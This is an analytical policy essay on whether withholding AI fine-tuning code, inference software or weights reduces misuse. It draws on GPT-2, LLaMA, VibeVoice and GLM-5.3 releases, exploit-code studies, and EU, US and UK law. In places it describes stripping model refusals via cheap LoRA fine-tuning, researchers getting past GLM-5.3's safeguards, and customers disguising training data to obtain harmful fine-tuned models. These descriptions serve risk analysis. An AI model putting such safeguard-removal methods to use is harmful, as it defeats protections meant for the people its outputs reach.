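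Sexual deepfakes are the best evidence that fine-tuning code can increase misuse, but several features that make the effect large are missing elsewhere.

Training data matters most. An adapter needs a few photographs to imitate a person, and most people have posted that many online. Adding biological knowledge or hacking skill takes specialised material that is much harder to collect.

Anyone can also see at once whether a picture looks like the intended person, and adjust the settings and try again if it doesn't. By contrast, a beginner who asks a model about a pathogen can't tell a correct answer from a confidently worded mistake without testing it in a laboratory.

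A sexual deepfake is itself all or most of the harm, whereas someone with an exploit or instructions for a weapon still has to carry out an attack. Software that improves a model's output may therefore increase sexual deepfakes almost immediately while leaving the hardest parts of a cyber or biological attack unchanged.

Voice fraud is an intermediate case. A short sample is enough to copy a voice, but the fraudster still has to know whom to call, hold a convincing conversation and collect the money.

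## What happened when developers held a component back

Developers have sometimes published one part of a model and withheld another. These releases are natural experiments, meaning that researchers didn't arrange them, but they are poor ones because developers tend to withhold whatever they think is most dangerous and hardly anyone counts misuse before and after. Researchers can still use them to measure how long it took others to replace the withheld part.

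Suppose a developer plans to withhold a component for D days, and others would need R days to supply it. The public then goes without it for the shorter of the two:

days without the component = min(D, R)

If D is 200 and R is 14, the last 186 days of withholding achieve nothing.

### GPT-2: small model first

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and said it would not release the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. It published a paper, the code for generating text and a small version with 124 million weights. It held back the larger versions, the training code and the training data, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

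Outsiders replaced the missing fine-tuning code first. By early March, Neil Shepperd, a programmer with no role at OpenAI, had published code for fine-tuning the small model, and the writer Gwern Branwen was using it to generate poetry. In April the data scientist Max Woolf packaged similar code so that people could run it with a few commands. Replacement code was therefore available in about three weeks, and a convenient version in about two months.

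The larger models' weights took much longer to come out. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million on August 20. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. They had adapted the training code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, which Google's free credits covered. OpenAI released its full model on November 5.

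OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 weights for about 38 weeks (D), and another group published a replication after 27 (R). The first replication may have come sooner, since OpenAI said in August 2019 that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them chose not to publish, which kept the weights scarce for longer than the technical difficulty alone would have.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 throughout the staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone was doing so. Outside researchers showed that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and a Cornell survey measured how credible people found news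 stories written by GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version with 774 million weights, so the last stage of the delay withheld very little extra persuasiveness.

One experiment came close to real misuse. In October 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 weights, Harvard student Max Weiss used a fine-tuned version of the model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the government's website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal, then told officials and withdrew them. Weiss needed only the weights already published and other people's fine-tuning code, so withholding OpenAI's training code didn't prevent the experiment.

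OpenAI found no surge in misuse after November, so the simplest explanation for the lack of misuse before then is that GPT-2 wasn't useful enough to criminals for the delay to matter much. It is also possible that the delay worked.

### LLaMA: the community writes the software

Meta's first LLaMA models are a better test of how quickly outsiders write software, because Meta supplied little of the software that made them popular. It published inference code for data-centre GPUs, but no version for laptops, no quantization code and no fine-tuning code. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved.

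| Date in 2023 | What happened | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Meta announces LLaMA and publishes its inference code | −7 |
| March 3 | Someone posts the weights on a file-sharing network | 0 |
| March 10 | Georgi Gerganov publishes llama.cpp, with 4-bit quantization | 7 |
| March 13 | Stanford researchers publish Alpaca, a fine-tuned version that follows instructions | 10 |
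| Mid-March | Eric Wang publishes Alpaca-LoRA, which does similar training on one gaming card | Under 20 |

Gerganov wrote in his notes that the first version of llama.cpp was "hacked in an evening". The Stanford team spent less than $500 generating training examples with an OpenAI model and less than $100 on computing. Wang used LoRA to reduce the computing further. In less than three weeks, people with a gaming graphics card or a laptop could run and adapt a model that Meta had meant for approved laboratories.

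These programmers had Meta's paper, which described the fairly conventional architecture, and its published code, which showed exactly how to run it. Withholding that code too would probably have delayed them by some days. Qwen3-Next is a better guide to how long an unfamiliar design takes to support, since support in llama.cpp took eleven weeks even though Alibaba withheld nothing.

LLaMA's weights were also harder to replace than the leak makes them look. They spread within a week because someone with access passed on a copy. The first good substitute for the smallest version was probably MPT-7B, which the company MosaicML released on May 5, ten weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. MosaicML said that MPT-7B matched the smallest LLaMA and cost about $200,000 to train. Better security at Meta might therefore have kept weights of this quality scarce for ten weeks instead of one, but once the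 weights were out, Meta couldn't stop anyone from writing llama.cpp.

Stanford took down Alpaca's public demonstration after about a week, citing the cost and the model's false statements, but left the training data and code online. This removed the easiest way to try the model, but anyone able to train it themselves could still do so.

Evidence of misuse is thin. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, warning of spam, fraud, malware and harassment, but they mostly described risks. The Washington Post reported that month on sexual chatbots that people had built with LLaMA. By then hobbyists were also publishing "uncensored" models derived from it. The original models had no refusal training to remove, so the new software mainly made the weights useful. Nobody seems to have counted spam or fraud from LLaMA before and after llama.cpp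 appeared, so although the case provides a good measure of R, it provides almost none of the tooling effect.

### VibeVoice: withdrawing code after release

In late August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, which can turn a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes between up to four voices. It released the weights and code under the permissive MIT licence. Microsoft had added a hidden watermark and an audible statement that the speech was AI-generated.

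Microsoft wrote in a notice on the project's GitHub page, dated September 5, that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The company disabled the whole page and later restored it without the code for generating speech. Microsoft did not say what these people had done, how many there were or how it had found out.

The withdrawal was only partial, since the weights for VibeVoice-1.5B stayed on Microsoft's Hugging Face page. A larger version disappeared from the page, but other users had already copied it and uploaded it again. Volunteers also published a copy of the code within days, and add-ons for popular image and audio software included their own copies. A week later, people could still install VibeVoice, though they might have needed one extra search to find it.

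R was close to zero in this case because replacing the code only meant uploading a file that thousands of people already had, whereas someone had to write GPT-2's fine-tuning code and llama.cpp. A developer that wants to withhold software therefore has to decide before publishing it. If the software was released under a permissive licence, the developer can't object to copies on legal grounds either.

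Microsoft was more careful with its next release, a smaller, faster VibeVoice model published in December 2025. It supplied a set of voices as ready-made files of numbers and left out the component that turns a recording into such a file. Users could make the model speak in the supplied voices but could not easily give it a stranger's voice. Because the missing component is a set of trained weights, outsiders can't replace it just by writing a program. They would have to train one that works with Microsoft's model. That makes the component much more promising to withhold than code, although the earlier version can still clone voices.

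### GLM-5.3: two weeks of hosted access

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a statement quoted by traeai, Z.ai cited "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would first test the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia isn't disinterested, since it wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, but others could check the claim against the public record.

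The delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights kept people from running the model privately, but people other than the partners could already use it through the developer's paid services. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API as available while the weights were still about two weeks away. Tse and colleagues instead describe a sequence in which partners tested the model first and wider access followed.

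Nobody replaced the weights during the delay, even though GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's training framework were already public. Outsiders still lacked the practice tasks, and according to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had needed so many that it used AI agents to build them. Replacing the weights would evidently have taken longer than the delay, so Z.ai's decision determined when people got them. Z.ai released them on August 25 or 28, depending on the account.

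Z.ai's delay of 11 to 14 days looks less impressive beside an ordinary release. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as Kimi K3's launch date and July 27 as the deadline for releasing its weights, a gap of 11 days. AISI also estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and a two-week delay adds only about a tenth to that.

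A short delay could still be useful if people used it to assess the model before its weights were released. The two government institutes published test results for Kimi K3 that still described the weights as forthcoming, so a public assessment was available before the release became irreversible. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the model became available to download.

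Defenders also got a small head start. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, Axios reported on the day of the announcement. Two weeks isn't long to fix that many. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to produce a fix and another 30 for users to install it.

The delay also did not produce safeguards that held up afterwards. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is included when someone downloads the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests, and say the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with safeguards in place. This compares an open model with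 hosted ones, so part of the difference comes from controls that Z.ai could not have included in the weights.

Tooling seems to have played no part in the decision, since Z.ai's reasons were all about what the model could do. Its model card directs users to inference engines that can run GLM-5.3, and these needed little or no new work because the architecture hadn't changed since GLM-5.2. While holding back the main model, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. The delay therefore withheld only whatever extra hacking ability the larger model has.

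### Code takes days, weights take months

Sorting these episodes by component rather than by model gives a clearer picture than any of them does alone.

| Component | How outsiders got it | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice speech code | Reposted existing copies | Days |
| LLaMA engine for laptops | Wrote it | 7 days after the leak |
| LLaMA weights | Leaked copy | 7 days |
| GPT-2 fine-tuning code | Wrote it | About 3 weeks |
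| LLaMA weights, smallest version | Trained a substitute | 10 weeks |
| GPT-2 weights, full version | Trained a substitute | 27 weeks |
| GLM-5.3 weights | Waited for Z.ai | More than 11 to 14 days |

Substitutes for withheld software appeared within about three weeks, while the fastest substitute for withheld weights took ten. Cost explains part of the difference. One person can write a fine-tuning program in their spare time, but the computing for GPT-2 cost about $50,000 and for MPT-7B about $200,000.

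These cases probably make software look easier to replace than it usually is, because they involve famous models that thousands of programmers wanted to use. If a developer withheld a program for an obscure model, nobody might bother to rewrite it, although few people would be likely to misuse that model either. But coding models have improved so much since 2023 that replacing a fine-tuning script would now probably take less than three weeks. There is no comparable case for a harness that contains real hacking expertise. The attack frameworks that the NCSC described in November 2026 were already public, so they don't show what happens when a developer withholds one.

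### Hosted fine-tuning as a stage

Z.ai went straight from hosted access to open weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), Thinking Machines proposes a stage between them. A developer would first let a limited group prompt the model through an API, then open the API to the public with monitoring. It could then offer hosted fine-tuning, and it would publish the weights only if the evidence from those stages supported doing so.

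The argument for the extra stage is that it gives customers most of what they want from open weights while the provider keeps control. Vetted defenders could adapt the model to find flaws before attackers had access to it. The developer could also learn what people do once they can customise the model. Thinking Machines also suggests giving vetted safety researchers direct access to the weights and internal signals, because researchers learned much of what they know about how shallow refusals are by studying open models.

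Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, and names it in the proposal, so it would profit if other developers adopted the idea, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong. But Tinker's main business is fine-tuning models whose weights are already public, so for those models it can't serve as a stage before release. A customer whom Tinker turns away can download the same model and train it elsewhere, so the service mostly adds convenience, for honest users and misusers alike. Hosted fine-tuning limits access only when the provider alone holds the weights, as OpenAI did in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiments. Those experiments also showed that customers can get harmful models out of this stage by disguising their training data.

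Thinking Machines calls its proposal a framework and "not a complete release standard", and says it still has to work out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping. Its account of Inkling's release mentions no trial period of public hosted access, perhaps because the company judged that model no more dangerous than existing open ones. Nobody has yet published misuse figures for a single model as it moved through all the stages.

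Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) puts these options on a single scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. GPT-2 was an example of staged release. Thinking Machines' fine-tuning stage would fall between API access and downloadable. VibeVoice is harder to place, because Microsoft moved the code back towards closed while the weights stayed downloadable. The paper does separate access to the model from the materials that help people assess its risks or reproduce it, but a single scale can't show a developer moving two components in different directions.

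Tse and colleagues instead sort models into risk zones that determine how they should be released. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage access, for example by hosting the model while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. The zone depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society can cope, so better defences can make an unchanged model safer to release.

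They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but it fits their own standard awkwardly. Green requires the risk to remain broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned. GLM-5.3's abilities didn't shrink between August 14 and the end of the month, and few organisations can have improved their defences much in two weeks. Z.ai could have learned more about the model in that time, and moving it from yellow to green would make sense if its partners' tests had shown it to be less dangerous than the company feared. But the evaluations that outsiders published in September suggested otherwise.

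### Separate conditions for tooling

None of these policies sets separate conditions for inference engines, quantization code or fine-tuning code. Tse and colleagues come closest, because they want developers to test how a model behaves after fine-tuning, quantization and several other changes, and to test again if its tool use or form of release changes. They say developers should assume that an attacker has the tooling, and take this into account when deciding whether to publish the weights. Their framework has no rule for publishing the weights but holding back a program.

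The replacement times suggest that this is the right priority for ordinary tooling. Requiring GLM-5.3's developer to withhold its quantization code would have had a negligible effect, because other people's code already worked on the model.

Developers sometimes license a model's weights and software differently. Meta released LLaMA's inference code under a standard open-source licence but limited the weights to non-commercial research. The RAIL licences, which forbid specified harmful uses, have separate versions for models, source code and applications. GLM-5.3's licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, but a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. That condition covers hosting rather than the software, and it exempts nearly everyone who might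 misuse the model. Licences also deter only people who fear enforcement, and criminals who hide their use of a model have little reason to fear it.

Developers can also withhold part of the weights, as Microsoft did with the second VibeVoice model. Tse and colleagues also mention early research on training a model so that selected abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the download. Researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale. If it worked on large models, outsiders would have to retrain the missing ability instead of writing a missing program, so replacement times would be closer to those in the lower half of the table.

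### Does publishing exploit code lead to attacks?

Four model releases are too few for statistics, but computer security offers a much larger set of cases. When researchers discover a software flaw, they often publish exploit code that demonstrates it. The flaw exists with or without the code, much as weights exist with or without convenient tooling. Thousands of flaws have had public exploit code and many thousands more have not, so one can compare the two groups to test whether attacks become more common when the code is public.

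In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied about 25,000 software flaws that became public between mid-2016 and mid-2018. Attackers exploited about 4% of them. The paper's model estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within a year, based on features such as the software's maker, what the flaw allows and whether exploit code is public. In the model, published demonstration code multiplied the odds of exploitation, p / (1 − p) where p is the probability, by about 4.5, and code in a ready-to-run attack toolkit multiplied them by about 7.4.

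A flaw with a 2% chance of exploitation has odds of 0.0204. Multiplying those odds by 4.5 gives a probability of about 8%, and multiplying them by 7.4 gives about 13%. The difference between these results is the part most relevant to AI tooling, because both kinds of code demonstrate the same flaw, but the toolkit version takes less skill to use and is associated with more attacks.

The model predicts attacks but doesn't establish what caused them. People write exploit code for easily exploited flaws in widely used software, and attackers prefer those flaws for the same reasons. Jacobs and colleagues partly adjust for this by including the software's maker and the type of flaw, but they can't account for everything that makes a flaw attractive. Sometimes the attacks come first and prompt researchers to write the code. The multipliers of 4.5 and 7.4 are therefore probably higher than the true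 effect of publication. A later version of EPSS, which Jacobs and colleagues described in 2023, uses far more data, and public exploit code is still one of its most useful predictors, but that version was also built for forecasting.

Two other studies look at publication more directly, though they concern information about flaws and not only code. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers disclosed to everyone at once with flaws they disclosed through restricted channels. Attacks on the first group spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş examined flaws that a few attackers had been exploiting secretly. Once the flaws became public, many more attackers began exploiting them, and the number of attacks rose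 by as much as 100,000 times.

Removing exploit code seems to work about as well as removing VibeVoice did. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft released fixes for serious flaws in Exchange, its email server. Eight days later a researcher posted exploit code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitHub took it down within hours. By then ESET had already found more than ten hacking groups using the flaws, and copies of the code were circulating elsewhere.

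These findings make it more plausible that packaging AI software increases misuse, but the multipliers can't be applied to it. Each piece of exploit code attacks one flaw and stops working on a computer once somebody installs the fix, whereas a fine-tuning library works on nearly any model and improves with each version. People whose photographs are online have no similar fix to protect them from an image adapter.

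Exploit code always demonstrates an attack, even when defenders run it to check their own systems. Most people who use llama.cpp or a LoRA library aren't attacking anyone, so withholding those tools would block far more legitimate use for each misuser stopped than withholding exploit code would.

Security companies can also recognise attempts to exploit a particular flaw by examining network traffic, which is how Jacobs and colleagues knew which flaws attackers were using. A phishing email or fake photograph carries no reliable trace of the library used to make it. Anyone building an equivalent of EPSS for AI tooling would have each tool's release date but data on almost none of the attacks.

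## Laws and hosting platforms: rules for weights and rules for tools

Most AI laws apply to models and the companies that develop them, and hardly any cover the software that runs, shrinks or fine-tunes a model. When lawmakers restrict AI software, they usually target programs made for a harmful purpose, as the UK Parliament did in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it restrict general-purpose tooling? | Status |
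|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Suppliers of parts for high-risk systems | No, if the tools are openly licensed | Law, though the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties |
| EU threshold for fine-tuners | Heavily modified general-purpose models | No | In use since August 2025 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Unpublished weights of the largest models | No | Abandoned in May 2025 |
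| US guidance on misuse (NIST AI 800-1) | Developers' risk management | No | Voluntary; second draft January 2025 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Advanced models and their developers | Apparently not | Not law on December 4, 2026 |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Tools made or adapted for that purpose | No | Passed, but not in force on August 25, 2026 |
| UK offence on intimate image generators | Tools made, adapted or supplied for that purpose | No | In force since June 29, 2026 |

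### The European exemption for open tools

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies part of such a system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help needed to comply. It exempts people who publish "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" under a free and open-source licence.

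If a company builds a hospital triage system on vLLM, for example, the volunteers who maintain vLLM don't have to give the company paperwork. The exemption doesn't cover the developer of a general-purpose model inside the same system, even if the weights are openly licensed. This is one of the few legal rules that separate open weights from open tooling, and it is more lenient towards the tooling.

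The exemption has little to do with misuse, though. If the EU repealed it, the maintainers would have to sign contracts and write documents, but a fraudster could still download and run vLLM. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until December 2027.

### A threshold far above any LoRA run

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, including documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The fine-tuner then takes on a provider's duties, but only for the modification.

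Removing a model's refusals takes nowhere near that much. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens:

original training = 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

threshold = 7.2 × 10²³ / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Volkov removed this model's refusals with LoRA in five minutes on one A100 chip, which can do at most about 312 trillion operations per second:

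LoRA run = 300 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ = 9.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

The threshold is about 2.6 million times higher. The same chip would have to run at full speed for 24 years to reach it.

More ambitious modifications also fall short of the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to restore biological knowledge that they had filtered out of their models, while a third of the original training would have been about 183 billion tokens. Even the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined, with a budget of at least $1 million, might stay under the threshold. OpenAI says the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips. A third of that is 700,000 hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

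The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should document a model, because a much lower one would turn thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers. But it doesn't help identify dangerous modifications, which can take very little compute. Lowering it wouldn't help much either, since people who strip safeguards anonymously are unlikely to submit documentation to the Commission.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code instead encourages the original developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

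### Weights and published software in the United States

American policy has also concentrated on weights. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the report in July 2024. The NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights at that point. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

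A week before that, the Commerce Department had published an export rule that would have required licences to send certain weights abroad. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted weights developers had already published, so even the government's most direct attempt to control weights did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

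Export regulations also generally don't apply to software that its author has made available to everyone without restricting further distribution. llama.cpp and the main fine-tuning libraries fit this description.

Exceptions include files that a 3D printer can use to make the frame or receiver of a gun, which remain subject to export controls after someone posts them online. American law can therefore restrict a published file if it comes close enough to being a weapon. But a LoRA library is more like the software that runs the printer, because it works with almost any training data rather than producing one kind of object.

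The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers tooling but does not try to restrict it. Its draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, advises developers to consider how an attacker might adapt a model and to test it accordingly. The second draft added advice for other organisations in the supply chain, including hosting platforms, and explained how to apply marginal risk to open models.

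Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article from that month, says each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of what their models do. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

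All of these powers apply to models or to the companies that develop them. None of the proposals, as Transformer describes them, would require licenses for inference engines or make anyone withhold fine-tuning code. The rules could still involve tooling indirectly, because an evaluator has to choose a harness and decide whether to fine-tune the model before testing it. The cyber tests showed that those choices can change the result considerably.

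### Britain's offence for tools made to abuse children

The UK chose to regulate some tools by their purpose. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering such a thing is also an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. These sections had not come into force as of August 25.

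The Act doesn't mention adapters, but its definition of a "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services. An adapter is electronic information, and someone who trains one to produce abuse images has made it for that use. It can't produce anything without a base model, but the word "facilitating" seems to cover a part that works only with other parts. According to the government's factsheet on the Act (2026), fine-tuned models of this kind were not illegal before it, although the images were.

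An ordinary fine-tuning library should fall outside the offence, even if an offender uses it, because nobody made or adapted it to produce abuse images. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no general exemption for them, so their protection comes from the purpose requirement. A court might have to decide how that requirement applies to a model whose maker knew that offenders preferred it. People accused of possessing or supplying a prohibited tool have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect.

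The same Act would extend an existing offence of possessing advice on abusing children to cover advice on creating AI abuse images. This could matter nearly as much as the restriction on tools, since instructions also help face-swapping programs spread. The government's factsheet describes guides circulating on the dark web that explain how to make such images.

A second offence, in section 99 of the Act, covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a tool for making fake intimate images. It carries a maximum sentence of three years and, unlike the section 72 offence, doesn't cover possession. It applies if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that the tool was for this use, so an uploader can't avoid liability just by giving an adapter an innocent name. Someone who took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make images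 without consent has a defence.

Section 99 came into force four days after Transformer reported on the adapters depicting American political figures. It probably wouldn't apply to whoever made them unless that person acted in the UK or was British. Both offences cover acts abroad by UK nationals and organisations formed under UK law, but most uploaders worldwide are neither.

An internet service provider that stores a user's file doesn't commit either offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removed it after finding out. This gives providers a good reason to act on reports, but less reason to look for unreported files.

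### Permission to test

Because of these offences, researchers may have to break the law to find out whether a model can produce abuse images. They may also have to make what section 72 bans to find out how easily someone could adapt the model.

The Act has defences for preventing and investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for people working for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. It also lets the government create a defence for authorised testers. The Home Office minister David Hanson argued in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that without this defence, developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The government widened its plan to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and more kinds of child abuse material.

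But a minister has to authorise the testers. That seems reasonable for abuse imagery, where the tests themselves may create illegal pictures. Requiring the same permission for fine-tuning research in general would be much more burdensome. If Dombrowski and colleagues had needed it to build their toolkit for removing safeguards, they might never have measured how much protection was left.

Britain already has a purpose-based rule for hacking tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program or data, intending someone to use it for computer crime, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. A prosecutor could perhaps use it against someone selling a harness and a modified model to ransomware gangs. It would be much harder to use against the supplier of a harness that security companies also rely on, and the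 attackers in the NCSC's November report used frameworks of that kind.

### One GLM-5.3 derivative removed, others left

Hosting platforms can act faster than courts. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company removed a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name indicated that it was for offensive hacking.

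A similar model from the same account stayed up. Its name mentioned only that its refusals had been removed, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts still offered models they openly advertised for attacks, and the creators of one GLM-5.3 derivative said they had tested it by generating ransomware and software that records keystrokes. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

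If the name was the reason, the rule controls advertising more than capability. It makes such models slightly harder to find and shows buyers that the site disapproves, which has some value, but an uploader can get around it by renaming the file. Under a more consistent policy, the site would also consider the training data, the description, the examples and the uploader's history, much as Britain's reasonable-person test depends on all the circumstances.

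The opposite policy, removing every model without refusals, would be easier to apply. But it would remove models that people use for fiction, security work and research, and base models that never had refusal training. Andrew Arditi, whose work made it easier to remove refusals without retraining the model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host the resulting models.

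GitHub has had a similar rule for software since 2024. It bans projects designed for making intimate deepfakes without consent, and projects that encourage or promote that use, but allows general image and video software. In January 2025, WIRED reported that more than a dozen programs people used to make such images had remained on the site.

GitHub's rule for exploit code depends on timing as well as purpose. After the dispute over the Exchange code it removed in 2021, GitHub revised its policy to allow exploits and other dual-use security research, but kept the right to restrict material that people were using in an active attack. This works for software flaws because a few days' delay gives people time to install the fix. It works less well for AI tooling, because a fine-tuning library will be just as useful to a misuser a month later and no fix is coming in the meantime.

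Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* in 2024. The report proposes dividing the work of reducing risk among the model's original provider, people who adapt it, services that host it and developers who build applications on it. The provider is best placed to test a model before release, and an adapter is best placed to find out how fine-tuning has changed it. A host can set rules for uploads and remove models that break them.

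This works well when everyone is trying to behave responsibly. A developer who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it can test for this and warn users. Someone who weakens them on purpose has no reason to cooperate, so the host has to find the model itself. But the host can't tell what a model is for by looking at its weights.

### Use restrictions that get lost

Developers can also write limits into a licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes several kinds. RAIL licences limit harmful use, and these limits generally carry over to derivatives. The Llama and Gemma licences set their own limits on use and redistribution. Some Creative Commons licences forbid sharing modified versions, so posting a fine-tuned copy breaks the licence whatever the copy is for.

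Most popular models have no such limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 307 of the top 500 models (61.4%) used permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. It argues that these licences don't allow restrictions on use. The accepted definition of open-source software rules out discrimination between fields of work, and Apache 2.0 lists all the conditions a person has to meet when passing the work on. A separate usage policy may therefore not legally bind someone who received the model under such a licence. Users may also not know that a policy exists. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, mostly use Apache 2.0, and their model cards don't mention the company's usage policy.

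A model's licence restrictions often disappear as people build on it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face to software on GitHub in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the developers dropped the model's restrictive terms by releasing the project under a permissive licence. Many of them were probably careless rather than malicious, but the next user still doesn't see the restrictions.

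Even a clear restriction is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people had used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The Japanese research group LLM-jp chose Apache 2.0 for its models partly for this reason. Its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that custom licences require honest users to spend time and get legal advice, while people who plan to misuse a model may ignore the terms.

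That argument is a little too strong. A licence can give a developer grounds to demand that a host remove a copy, and it can deter a company with assets to lose, even if it does little to stop an anonymous fraudster.

### Should anyone restrict general-purpose tooling?

A supporter of restrictions could point out that ordinary users depend most on ready-made software. Much of that software passes through two companies, GitHub and Hugging Face, which makes it easier to control than if it were spread across thousands of websites. A restriction can also be useful without stopping everyone. If it discouraged the half of potential deepfake-makers who were acting on impulse, many people would be spared.

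US copyright law also provides a precedent. It bans software "primarily designed" to break digital locks, even though some people want to break them for lawful reasons. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that code is a form of speech but held that the order targeted what the program did.

DeCSS supports the other side equally well, because copies stayed easy to find and people printed the code on T-shirts. The licences on llama.cpp and most fine-tuning libraries expressly allow copying, so if the American and European platforms all deleted them, someone elsewhere could legally repost them the same day. Even when developers withheld software that nobody else had, others built replacements in about three weeks or less.

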